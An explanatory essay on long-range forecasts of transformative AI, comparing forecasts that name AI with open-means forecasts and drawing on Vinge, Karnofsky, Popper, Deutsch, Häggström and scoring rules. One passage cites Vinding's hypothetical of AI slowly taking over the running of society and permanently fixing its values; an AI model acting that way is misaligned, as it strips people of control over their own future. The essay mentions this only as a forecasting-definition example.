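# Long-range forecasts of transformative AI: naming the technology or allowing for unknown advances

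## Two ways to forecast a distant future

People who forecast technology decades ahead have to choose how specific to be. Some name the technology they expect to change the world, which today is usually artificial intelligence (AI), as in "AI will transform the economy by 2040." Others predict only the change, as in "something will transform the economy this century." The vaguer forecast is safer because it comes true if the AI forecast does, and it could also come true through a new source of energy, a discovery in biology or an invention that has no name yet. But it is less useful, because nobody can prove it wrong before 2100 or prepare for an unspecified change.

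Critics of the AI forecast call it a narrow guess, because many of the largest changes in history came from advances nobody had imagined beforehand. Defenders answer that a forecast that names no technology can't be checked.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to or larger than those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, including Holden Karnofsky, who uses it in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* for AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Writing in about 2021, he put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. This is a named-technology forecast, in which the forecaster specifies which technology will bring about the change. In an open-means forecast, the forecaster specifies a capability or an effect and leaves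 open which technology will produce it.

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. For someone writing in 2026, "by 2040" means a horizon of 14 years and "this century" means about 74. During that time, unknown unknowns (possibilities the forecaster has not thought of) can turn up. A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. The two sentences about the economy have no resolution criterion because they give no measure of "transform".

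Whether a forecast names a technology is separate from whether it can be checked. "AI will one day change everything" names a technology, but no event could refute it. A statistician could check the forecast "World output will double within some ten-year period before 2100", even though it names no technology.

### Technology, effect and date

Long-range forecasts can usefully be sorted by whether they describe a component, a complete system or a capability. Kott and Perconti (2018) used these categories in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* to classify 81 statements about the military technology of 2020. The statements came from 1990s sources ranging from a formal report for a defence think tank to an adventure novel. A component does nothing for a user until someone builds it into a larger system. A complete system works and is in the hands of the people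 who will use it. A capability is something the user will be able to do by means of "some, possibly unspecified, system".

In AI, a new chip design would be a component, and a program that does scientific research unaided would be a system. "Research at ten times today's pace" would be a capability, which could in principle come from genetically enhanced scientists as well as from machines. A forecast of such a capability is an open-means forecast.

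Kott and Perconti also needed a rule for judging whether a forecast had come true. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, engineers had built the system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations, a company had offered it for sale, or someone had put it into operational use, even experimentally. They chose not to require the highest grade on the military's readiness scale, which demands success in real missions, because the opportunity for missions depends on politics. Their rule therefore tests whether a technology exists by a given date, not how it affects warfare. A forecast of transformative AI is about the technology's effect, so building an impressive machine would not be enough to make it true.

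Kott and Perconti excluded some material because it was vague. They thought a 1992 assessment prescient but left it out because its author had given no target date, and they dropped statements such as "growing role of information". The remaining statements did rather well by their count, but their expert assessors sometimes had to guess which features the forecaster had intended. Kott and Perconti also let the assessors give partial credit, and explained why with a made-up case in which a forecaster expects technology X to perform functions Y and Z, and thirty years later X exists and performs Y, but nobody wants Z any more.

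Forecasts thus make separate claims about which technology will arrive, what effect it will have and when, and one can be wrong while the others hold. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to exist within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that error does not refute his choice of technology or his claim that such a machine would be the last invention people need make. Theodore Modis, who fits growth curves to technological trends, chose the right technology but underestimated how widely it would be used. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Critics of named-technology forecasts have in mind the remaining case, in which the effect arrives on time through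 a different technology.

A forecast date for "AI" means little unless the forecaster specifies the effect being predicted. Karnofsky cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. The survey's organisers asked a random subset when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the median was about 2138. Machines that met the first description should make all occupations automatable soon afterwards, so most of the gap of nearly 80 years probably comes from the wording. Karnofsky interprets the gap as a sign that the researchers were not thinking very hard about the questions.

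### Vinge in 1983 and 1993

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, made both kinds of forecast about the same event. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first in print on the subject. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote, and history would then reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which people of the present could understand nothing. The passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, does not mention computers. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge was more certain of the outcome than of the technical process behind it, which "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". He gave no year, but he hinted at an outer limit by saying that writers who set a story more than a century ahead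 would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge's open-means forecast specified the kind of thing that would cause the change, but not how anyone would make it. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" brought on by the ever faster progress of technology in general. Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which specified only the pace of change. He explained in a 2001 interview that the fundamental reason for the change is that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

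Ten years later he was much more definite. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things for "the next thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

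He still did not bet on a single technology. He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- links between computers and people so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

He gave the existence of several routes as a further reason for confidence, and thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI from nothing. It is less clear how much confidence the list should add. By his own account, the three routes that involve computers depend in large part on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on the hardware trend. If that trend had stalled, as he admitted it might in the early 2000s, all three would have become doubtful together, leaving only the biological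 route. Every route was also an idea already in circulation in 1993, so the list allows for uncertainty about which known route might succeed, but not for unknown advances.

He also did not specify what would count as the event happening. In the same paper, Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". The event had therefore happened before he gave his talk if the criterion is a test score, but not if it is the end of the human era, which he expected shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Anyone scoring his forecast when the range closes in 2030 will have to choose between these very different criteria.

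Vinge was also less consistent about the date than the famous sentence suggests. In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), the online copy of a 1995 interview, he allowed fifty years, until about 2045. He added that if the singularity cannot happen, fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why. This is useful because it tells readers roughly when they can judge the forecast.

Vinge's 1983 forecast left the technology open, but later readers have tended to assume a specific one. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes the *Omni* sentence and explains it as a forecast of superintelligent AI, which would come about once humans design an AI that can improve its own design. Most people may well picture the event this way now, but the quoted words are broader. A reader who knew Vinge only through such summaries would think he had named the technology.

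### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists, divide the people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, will transform society. Fisher and Severini set aside whether the result would be good or bad. They distinguish a strong and a weak position within each camp.

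| Position | What its holders believe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | Radical change through technology is inevitable | Vinge; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| Weak transformationalist | Such change is likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | The philosopher Nick Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-range prediction is worth attempting, but the transformationalists have the wrong model or the wrong rate | Modis |
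| Strong skeptic | Nobody can meaningfully predict technology so far ahead, or shorter-range predictions should take priority | The philosopher Margaret Boden |

Vinge doesn't fit neatly into his category. In 1993 he made the conditional claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and in the paragraph just before, he allowed that it might not happen at all. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he called it "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future short of a catastrophe. On this reading, he shares at least Bostrom's feasibility condition, and the distinction between strong and weak depends on how prominently a writer states that condition.

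*Making AI Inevitable* argues that the two camps disagree less about the machines than about history. Fisher and Severini reduce the dispute to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. Their best example is the disagreement between Modis and Kurzweil, which more knowledge of computer chips would not obviously resolve. Much of the data in Kurzweil's book came from Modis's research, but Kurzweil sees lasting exponential growth in it, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten.

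The evidence for the claim is a close reading of prominent writers, which does not measure what leads experts in general to their views. Fisher and Severini also report some skeptics' reasons that are plainly technical. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, doubts that systems that learn from human behaviour will exceed it, and researchers can test that. The claim seems sounder for forecasts many decades ahead, where there is little data to argue over, than for the next ten years, which is as far ahead as Acemoglu was willing to look.

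The classification also leaves out people who expect an upheaval this century from a source that nobody has yet thought of. They would make the narrow-guess critique, and they would count as skeptics about AI but transformationalists about technology.

### The narrow-guess critique and the testability reply

Such a critic can accept that AI matters, that it will keep improving, and even that a transformation is coming, but objects to how the forecasters came to name AI as the cause. They chose it from the technologies that people can describe today, and that list cannot include unknown unknowns. The longer the horizon, the more time there is for something off the list to arrive first or to matter more. Which technology looks most likely also depends partly on when the forecast is written. The historian Henry Adams based his 1904 law of accelerating progress on the growth of coal extraction,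 and Vinge in 1993 worked from computer hardware. Each used the conspicuous technology of his day as a guide to progress as a whole. Adding more candidates does not solve this, because they also come from present ideas. On this view, forecasters who give AI nearly all of the probability implicitly claim that their list is close to complete, which they cannot know.

Defenders of named-technology forecasts argue that a forecast should let people track progress toward the predicted event. Karnofsky compares his method to watching a pan of water that has no bubbles yet but has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and will boil at 212. He admits that no agreed scale exists for how transformative AI is, and hopes to use underlying trends such as the size and cost of AI models instead. Forecasters can follow such trends only if they know which technology to watch. Those who expect a transformative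 effect from some unspecified advance can write a precise resolution criterion for it, but they may learn nothing from that criterion until the effect arrives or the century ends, whereas those who have named AI can find out within a few years that they are off course.

Naming the technology also lets people act. Kott and Perconti note that armed forces use technology forecasts to decide which systems to develop and pay for, and nobody can order a weapon, fund a laboratory or draft a safety rule for a technology that has not been described. Forecasters can name AI without being certain that it will arrive. Karnofsky gives transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100, which leaves a one-third chance that it does not arrive this century. Some defenders add that AI, if it comes, would produce many of the inventions that nobody can now foresee. They also object that the critique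 applies equally to every technology anyone might name, at every date, including the ones that turn out to be right, so forecasters cannot use it to decide which names to drop.

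## The argument that future inventions cannot be predicted

Critics who call AI a narrow guess mostly appeal to history. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show by logic alone that nobody can foresee the advances that shape it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can discover laws or trends in history and use them to foretell where humanity is going. Marx's forecast that capitalism must collapse into socialism is a standard example. Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but, according to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he came to think they showed only that historicism was a poor method. His preface of 1957 outlines what he considered a refutation:

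1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can forecast events the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are pursuing an aim they cannot achieve.

Popper immediately limited this conclusion to the part of history that new knowledge influences. He accepted that economists could still predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what farmers would later learn about producing food and managing land.

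Popper gave two arguments for the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The shorter one is that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." For example, if someone in 1957 had had a full and correct account of the internet, it would already have been part of what was known in 1957.

Popper published the long version of the argument in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, and credited its method to Alan Turing, who had suggested it to him in about 1950. It applies to any predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict its own future results. Suppose a computer has to predict its own state an hour from now. It must describe its starting state and every step it will take during the hour, including the steps of the prediction itself, so it can't produce the answer before the hour is over. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically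 predict its own future knowledge, since its scientists and their computers are part of it. An outsider would not have this timing problem, but would need to know nearly everything the discoverers knew.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. Most AI forecasters attempt something weaker. Karnofsky, for example, gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, without describing anyone's future calculations step by step.

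### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's prophecies

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the short argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Another asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes he has just invented it. MacIntyre extended this to every invention that consists in working out a radically new concept, because a forecaster can't predict such an invention in full without stating the concept, and so inventing it.

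David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, turned Popper's argument into a rule for forecasters. In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, he told Joe Walker that a legitimate prediction rests on a good explanation, one that is hard to alter while still accounting for the facts, whereas a prophecy claims to know an outcome that depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

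Deutsch's example is a forecast of energy production made in 1900. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. New moral and political ideas can upset a forecast just as easily. Deutsch supposes that somebody tells the forecaster, by magic, that nuclear power is coming. The forecaster might conclude that carbon dioxide will not build up in the atmosphere, and would be wrong again, because he could not foresee an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

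Even astronomers' predictions depend on future technology. Mars will keep to its calculated orbit only if nobody learns how to move the planet and decides to do it. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Milan Ćirković and Mark Walker (2021) argue more generally that the universe will probably become less predictable as more of it comes under intentional control.

Deutsch also objects to putting probabilities on such outcomes. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how those objects move. He thinks nobody can do the same for objects from the far edge of the solar system or beyond it. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a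 critical summary of a talk he gave in Oxford, he rejects it because people do not know what the possible outcomes are, what steps lead to them or what options they will have along the way. A forecaster who divides 100% among a list of outcomes leaves no probability for an outcome that a later discovery will add to the list.

### Masrani, Daniel and the critics of AI 2027

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), Vaden Masrani used Popper's argument against longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions and who often worry about superintelligent AI. He gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction.

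He was replying to Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had pointed out that climatologists make useful forecasts for 2100. Daniel argued that forecasting AI may be harder but is not a different kind of task, since people in both fields can project current trends. For example, if the price of computing kept falling at its historical rate, one could work out when a given sum would buy as much computing as a human brain performs.

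Masrani answers that climatologists rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas forecasters of AI rely on trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produced them. He took the distinction from Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought astronomers could predict eclipses because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent," whereas human society has none of these properties.

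Climate forecasts do not fit neatly into Masrani's distinction. Physics tells climatologists roughly how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but the amount people will emit by 2100 depends on what they invent and decide, as Deutsch's own example of nuclear power shows. Climatologists therefore make conditional forecasts, which combine physical laws with an assumed path of emissions. An AI forecast that begins "If computing keeps getting cheaper" is also conditional. Its main weakness is that no known law connects cheap computing to superintelligence in the way the greenhouse effect connects carbon dioxide to warming. This justifies wide margins of error but does not make the forecast nonsensical, and Masrani himself allows people to extrapolate trends as long as they do not do so arbitrarily far.

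In 2025 followers of Deutsch brought the same argument against AI 2027, a scenario with specific dates in which AI automates AI research. They objected that its writers were extrapolating the growth of knowledge, which is impossible in principle, not just difficult, because that growth depends on explanations nobody has yet thought of. They also rejected the defence that the scenario might be wrong only about its dates, arguing that it still assumes the outcome is inevitable.

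McDonough also argues that when people take a forecast seriously, their reactions can change the outcome. When Marx published his account of how capitalism would fail, capitalists could read it and change their practices. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect." A forecast of transformative AI could similarly attract investment that hastens the technology or persuade governments to restrict it. Forecasters can try to allow for such reactions, but people may respond in ways the forecasters did not think of.

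### What a forecaster can leave blank

Popper's short argument is certain because it rests on a definition. Nobody can now have knowledge that people will only gain later, but it doesn't follow that they will gain much of it, or that what they learn will upset any particular forecast. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares the argument to a professor telling his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay readily accepts that the future will bring many surprises, but only because the past did, so critics of named-technology forecasts still need evidence from history.

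A forecaster can also predict whether a discovery will happen, how fast such discoveries will come or what effect they will have without saying what will be discovered. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, so a mathematician can be confident that someone will break the record for the largest known prime if people keep searching. She can't say which number it will be, because identifying the number and proving that it is prime would break the record.

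MacIntyre's speaker could have made an open-means forecast, such as "Within ten years somebody will find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them." This does not describe a wheel and leaves the inventing to others. A forecaster can also name a technology without inventing it if the concept already exists. Mises Wire notes that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television, although they did not understand how to build a set. AI is in much the same position. I. J. Good could describe an ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s without knowing how to make one, so predicting its arrival does not mean inventing it. MacIntyre's argument applies fully to concepts that nobody has yet formed, which no named-technology forecast mentions.

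Malthus's mistake illustrates the difference between the content of discoveries and their rate. He would have done better to assume that farmers would keep finding ways to raise their yields, which he could have done without knowing anything about synthetic fertiliser. Such an assumption can fail, as Masrani says of all trends, but it fails because conditions change, and a forecaster can watch for such changes.

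Effects can be easier to predict than the means of achieving them. Ćirković and Walker say that things under intentional control are typically less predictable, yet the temperature of a heated room is more predictable than the temperature outside, because someone has chosen it and the heating maintains it. When people badly want a result and have several ways to get it, an observer may be able to predict the result without knowing which way will work.

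Chess provides a cleaner case, and the summary of Deutsch's Oxford talk uses it against him. It borrows the example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. A weaker player cannot predict the moves of a much stronger one, since anyone who could would play equally well. The weaker player can still be nearly sure of losing. The standard rating system for chess even puts a number on this expectation:

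expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is about 0.91. The formula uses only past results and no information about openings or tactics, even though the stronger player may win with an idea that neither player has seen before.

So probability can sometimes apply even when a new idea decides the outcome. But the chess example gives only limited support to forecasts of AI, because chess has fixed rules, an agreed definition of winning and an enormous stock of recorded games. Nobody has a comparable record of researchers attempting to build a superintelligent machine. Walker raised a related point in his interview, using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where people can survey the possibilities before acting, and large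 worlds, where they have to deal with them as they come up. The next 75 years of technology are a large world. A probability of transformative AI by 2100 is therefore a considered judgement, and the best available check on it is the forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

### Confident denials

People who say that superintelligence will not arrive this century are also making a claim about future knowledge. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, took this up in a 2017 blog post called *Vulgopopperianism*. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, had given a seminar attacking him and Nick Bostrom for worrying about superintelligent machines. All three agreed that such machines are possible in principle, because intelligence comes from physical processes and evolution is unlikely to have reached the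 maximum with the human brain. Häggström therefore framed the dispute as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not attain it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can attain it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

In Popper's best-known example of scientific testing, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white," but no number of white swans can prove it. Häggström reports that his colleagues treated H1 like the claim about white swans. They would accept it until someone built a superintelligent machine, and they dismissed all evidence for H2 as "mere logical possibility." He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who arrange the burden of proof this way to favour the hypothesis they already prefer.

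He then imagined an opponent who does the reverse. This person says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, such as a proof that a computer could find the right program only by searching blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until somebody identifies the obstacle, the opponent says, everyone should accept H2. Häggström considers this just as arbitrary, and argues that neither side's position should be accepted merely because the other side hasn't proved its own.

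A Facebook discussion prompted Häggström's post. Someone there asked Dubhashi whether H2 might deserve attention even if it was improbable, given how much was at stake. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that he also ignored the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published detailed arguments that this chance was tiny, whereas nobody had done the equivalent for superintelligence.

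Häggström's reasoning also applies to Masrani. If it is nonsensical to say that AGI will exist within 50 years, because nobody can know what people will discover, then it is equally nonsensical to say that it won't. A consistent Popperian has to leave the question open, which is no reason to ignore it. Deutsch might answer that people should act on the best explanation available, and that nobody has explained how to get from present machines to a superintelligent one. But that supports a forecast for 2100 only if one assumes that researchers will not find the explanation before then.

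Some critics of AI 2027 made that sort of assumption. They said that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, then predicted that enlarging present language models will not produce AGI, that AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy, and that AI will cause no long-term unemployment. They may be right about any of these, but by their own principle they could not know what kind of breakthrough is needed until someone has made it.

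Deutsch's own expectations raise the same problem. In his Oxford talk he argued for essentially open-ended technological progress. According to the critical summary, he made the mistake he had warned against by describing future technology using today's ideas. One of his defenders replied in the discussion that Deutsch says people can flourish if they learn how, but does not predict that they will learn. That reply defends the conditional claim, but Deutsch also told Walker that only rapid growth of knowledge will save civilisation, and that fundamental discoveries help to protect people from dangers they don't yet know about. These are reasonable claims about the effects of discoveries nobody has made, and accepting them means accepting that people can reason about the effects of future knowledge without knowing what it will be.

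Deutsch has even praised a forecast that gave a date. In an essay published in the West in 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik argued that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. Deutsch told Walker that Amalrik had explained why the system could not last and was only five years out. (The Soviet Union formally dissolved in 1991.) Amalrik was wrong about the cause, however, since he expected the collapse to come from a war with China that never happened. If a good explanation can support a forecast about an entire society more than ten years ahead, then Deutsch's rule does not exclude every long-range forecast of AI. Whether it excludes a particular forecast depends on how good the explanations behind it are.

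### Exploratory engineering

Walker asked Deutsch about a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* on humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had attached a deadline, that was a prophecy and he should not have made it. He was willing to defend the more modest claim that nothing in current biology suggests that a law of physics limits how long humans can live.

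Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his proposals for building machines out of individual molecules, uses a method he calls exploratory engineering to estimate what future technology could do. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he accepted that nobody can know in advance what scientists will learn. But an engineer can use known scientific laws to work out what a device would do, even if nobody yet has the tools to build it. The engineer chooses a simple design, makes pessimistic assumptions and leaves large safety margins. If the device still works on paper, future engineers with more knowledge and better tools should be able to do at least as well, so the design gives a lower bound on future capability.

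Spaceflight is the classic success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs to gain roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, as Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The ratio of these speeds is 2.14, so the rocket has to start out about e^2.14, or 8.5, times as heavy as it finishes. Engineers can achieve this with difficulty, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up. Someone with this calculation knew decades in advance that chemical rockets could reach orbit. They could not have worked out from it that the first satellite would launch in 1957, on a rocket that burned kerosene.

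Drexler's own proposals give reason for caution about the method. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the molecular assemblers Drexler described could not work, and forty years after *Engines of Creation* nobody has built one. A lower bound is only as reliable as the analysis behind it, and even a sound analysis cannot show that anybody will want the device or pay for it.

Popper had allowed for work of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he contrasted predicting that a typhoon is coming with predicting that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand one. He called the latter a technological prediction and did not object to it. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the likelihood of a singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. That seems about right for AI in general. The human brain shows that physical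 law permits at least human-level intelligence in an object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. This is a lower bound on what matter can do, and Häggström's opponents accepted it. It is weaker than Tsiolkovsky's result, though, because he had a calculation for a machine that people might build, and engineers do not know how to build a brain.

### What the argument still rules out

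Forecasters cannot accurately describe the ideas that will lead to transformative AI unless researchers already have those ideas. Writers who describe future breakthroughs in detail therefore have to use techniques that someone has already thought of. These techniques are best read as placeholders for whatever researchers actually find.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends also rules out the claim that AI must arrive because technology always advances. This counts against the strong transformationalists, who consider radical change inevitable, but much less against people who expect it only if certain trends continue.

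Most importantly for the narrow-guess critique, nobody can claim to have a complete list of the technologies that might transform the world. A forecaster can still defend the claim that AI will probably transform society by 2060 without knowing what else people will invent. But no study of AI alone could establish that AI will change the world more than anything else this century, because that claim compares AI with inventions nobody has described. Karnofsky's probabilities concern only AI. His two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 leaves open whether something unforeseen will transform society before then, and Popper's argument gives no way to estimate how likely that is.

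## Why forecasts are asked to be specific, and what detail costs

Popper's argument doesn't rule out putting a probability on AI, but nobody can check forecasters' calibration if their statements are vague. "AI may well change everything" has no deadline and no resolution criterion, and "may well" could mean 30% or 90%.

People differ more than they realise over what vague phrases about probability mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" that Soviet satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office that wrote the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

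The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score numerical forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score in its usual modern form is

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast four events:

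| Event | Anna | Ben | Happened? | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 70% | 50% | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| D | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Anna wins despite her bad miss on event C because her forecasts for the other three events were confident and right. But exaggerating her confidence could not have improved her expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

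Four questions are too few to separate skill from luck. A forecaster who makes one prediction for 2100 will get only one score, and she probably won't live to see it. So the score is most useful to people who make many forecasts about the near future.

### Whether "transformative AI" is too vague to score

Karnofsky's forecasts have dates and probabilities but no clear way to judge whether they came true. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he says the reports behind his estimates focus almost entirely on "one number", the year by which transformative AI will be developed. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, objected in a comment on the series that nobody could tell when that year had come.

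Vinding thought that Karnofsky's phrase "qualitatively different future" could cover many things. The usual comparison with the industrial revolution is a little more specific, but he argued that computers may already have met that standard. By his figures, the world economy almost tripled during the roughly 80 years of the industrial revolution, from 1760 to 1840. In the 80 years to 2020, it grew about thirtyfold, while the Soviet Union collapsed and China rose. Software was one of several causes, though a necessary one, and the definition does not specify how much of the change AI must cause.

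A third definition is software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. Vinding found this more precise but thought it left out much of what people worry about. The economy could grow by only 1% a year for 150 years while AI gradually took over running society and permanently fixed its values, and the definition would not count that as transformative.

Karnofsky accepted that his definition was not suitable for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. He kept it because it pointed at something important and he had seen no better way to do that. Vinding asked why anyone should then attach a figure such as "more than 10% by 2036" to it. That seems a fair criticism of the number's precision, but it is less damaging to Karnofsky's purpose in using the number, which is to persuade people that the possibility deserves attention now.

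Definitions based on effects are also difficult to apply because whether a system qualifies depends on the rest of the world as well as on the machine. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* describes a hypothetical AI system from 2025 that could have set off a new industrial revolution if a better system had not done so first in 2026. It is unclear whether the 2025 system would count as transformative. Some forecasters also believe that existing AI would eventually transform society even if nobody improved it, which would mean that transformative AI is already here under some definitions.

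Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud, which has a clear outline from far away but turns into mist as one enters it. An article in *Nature* has already argued that current AI counts as AGI. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version asked for measurable milestones, the author replied that no crisp definition would serve the same purpose, because he wanted to know by when people must have done their work on AI safety. He could forecast when AI will be able to replace workers in 99% of fully remote jobs, but he would then have to estimate how that date relates to the deadline he cares about. A precise question therefore still leaves some vagueness, because the forecaster has to make a separate and often unstated judgement about why its answer matters.

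### Testing an open-means forecast

An open-means forecast can have a resolution criterion as strict as any other. Such a forecast might read, "By the end of 2060, world output adjusted for inflation will in some calendar year be at least 30% higher than in any earlier year, according to the World Bank. Probability: 15%." That is about ten times the recent growth rate of about 3% a year. The phrase "than in any earlier year" rules out growth that is only recovery, since an economy that a war had cut in half might grow by 30% as it recovered.

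This forecast would be harder to check if it named AI as the cause of the growth, because somebody would have to decide how much of the growth came from AI and how much from energy, biology or better government. Economists still argue about what caused the industrial revolution.

The open version has weaknesses too. It would miss Vinding's slow takeover, and the World Bank's figures might not capture the value of entirely new goods. It also gives its author few early signs to watch for, because almost anything could cause 30% growth.

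### How probabilities combine

Each detail that makes a forecast easier to score also gives it another way to fail. The probability that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

A and B together can never be more likely than A alone, because their joint probability is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, which is at most 1. Suppose AI will transform the economy only if researchers find the right method, chips become cheap enough, companies build enough data centres, governments permit it and businesses adopt it. If each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Many listeners would guess higher, and people in experiments often judge a detailed story more likely than a single claim it contains.

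Adding alternative routes, by contrast, makes a result more likely, because any one of them is enough. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.67³, or about 30%, which leaves a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. Each route could be a chain of five steps like the one above, so a forecaster could describe fifteen uncertain steps and still expect the result.

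Real routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three need much cheaper computing, which has a 50% chance of arriving. If it does, each route has a 66% chance of working. Each route still has a 33% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 70% to 48%. Vinge's list of four routes to superhuman intelligence had this problem because three of them relied on the same hardware trend.

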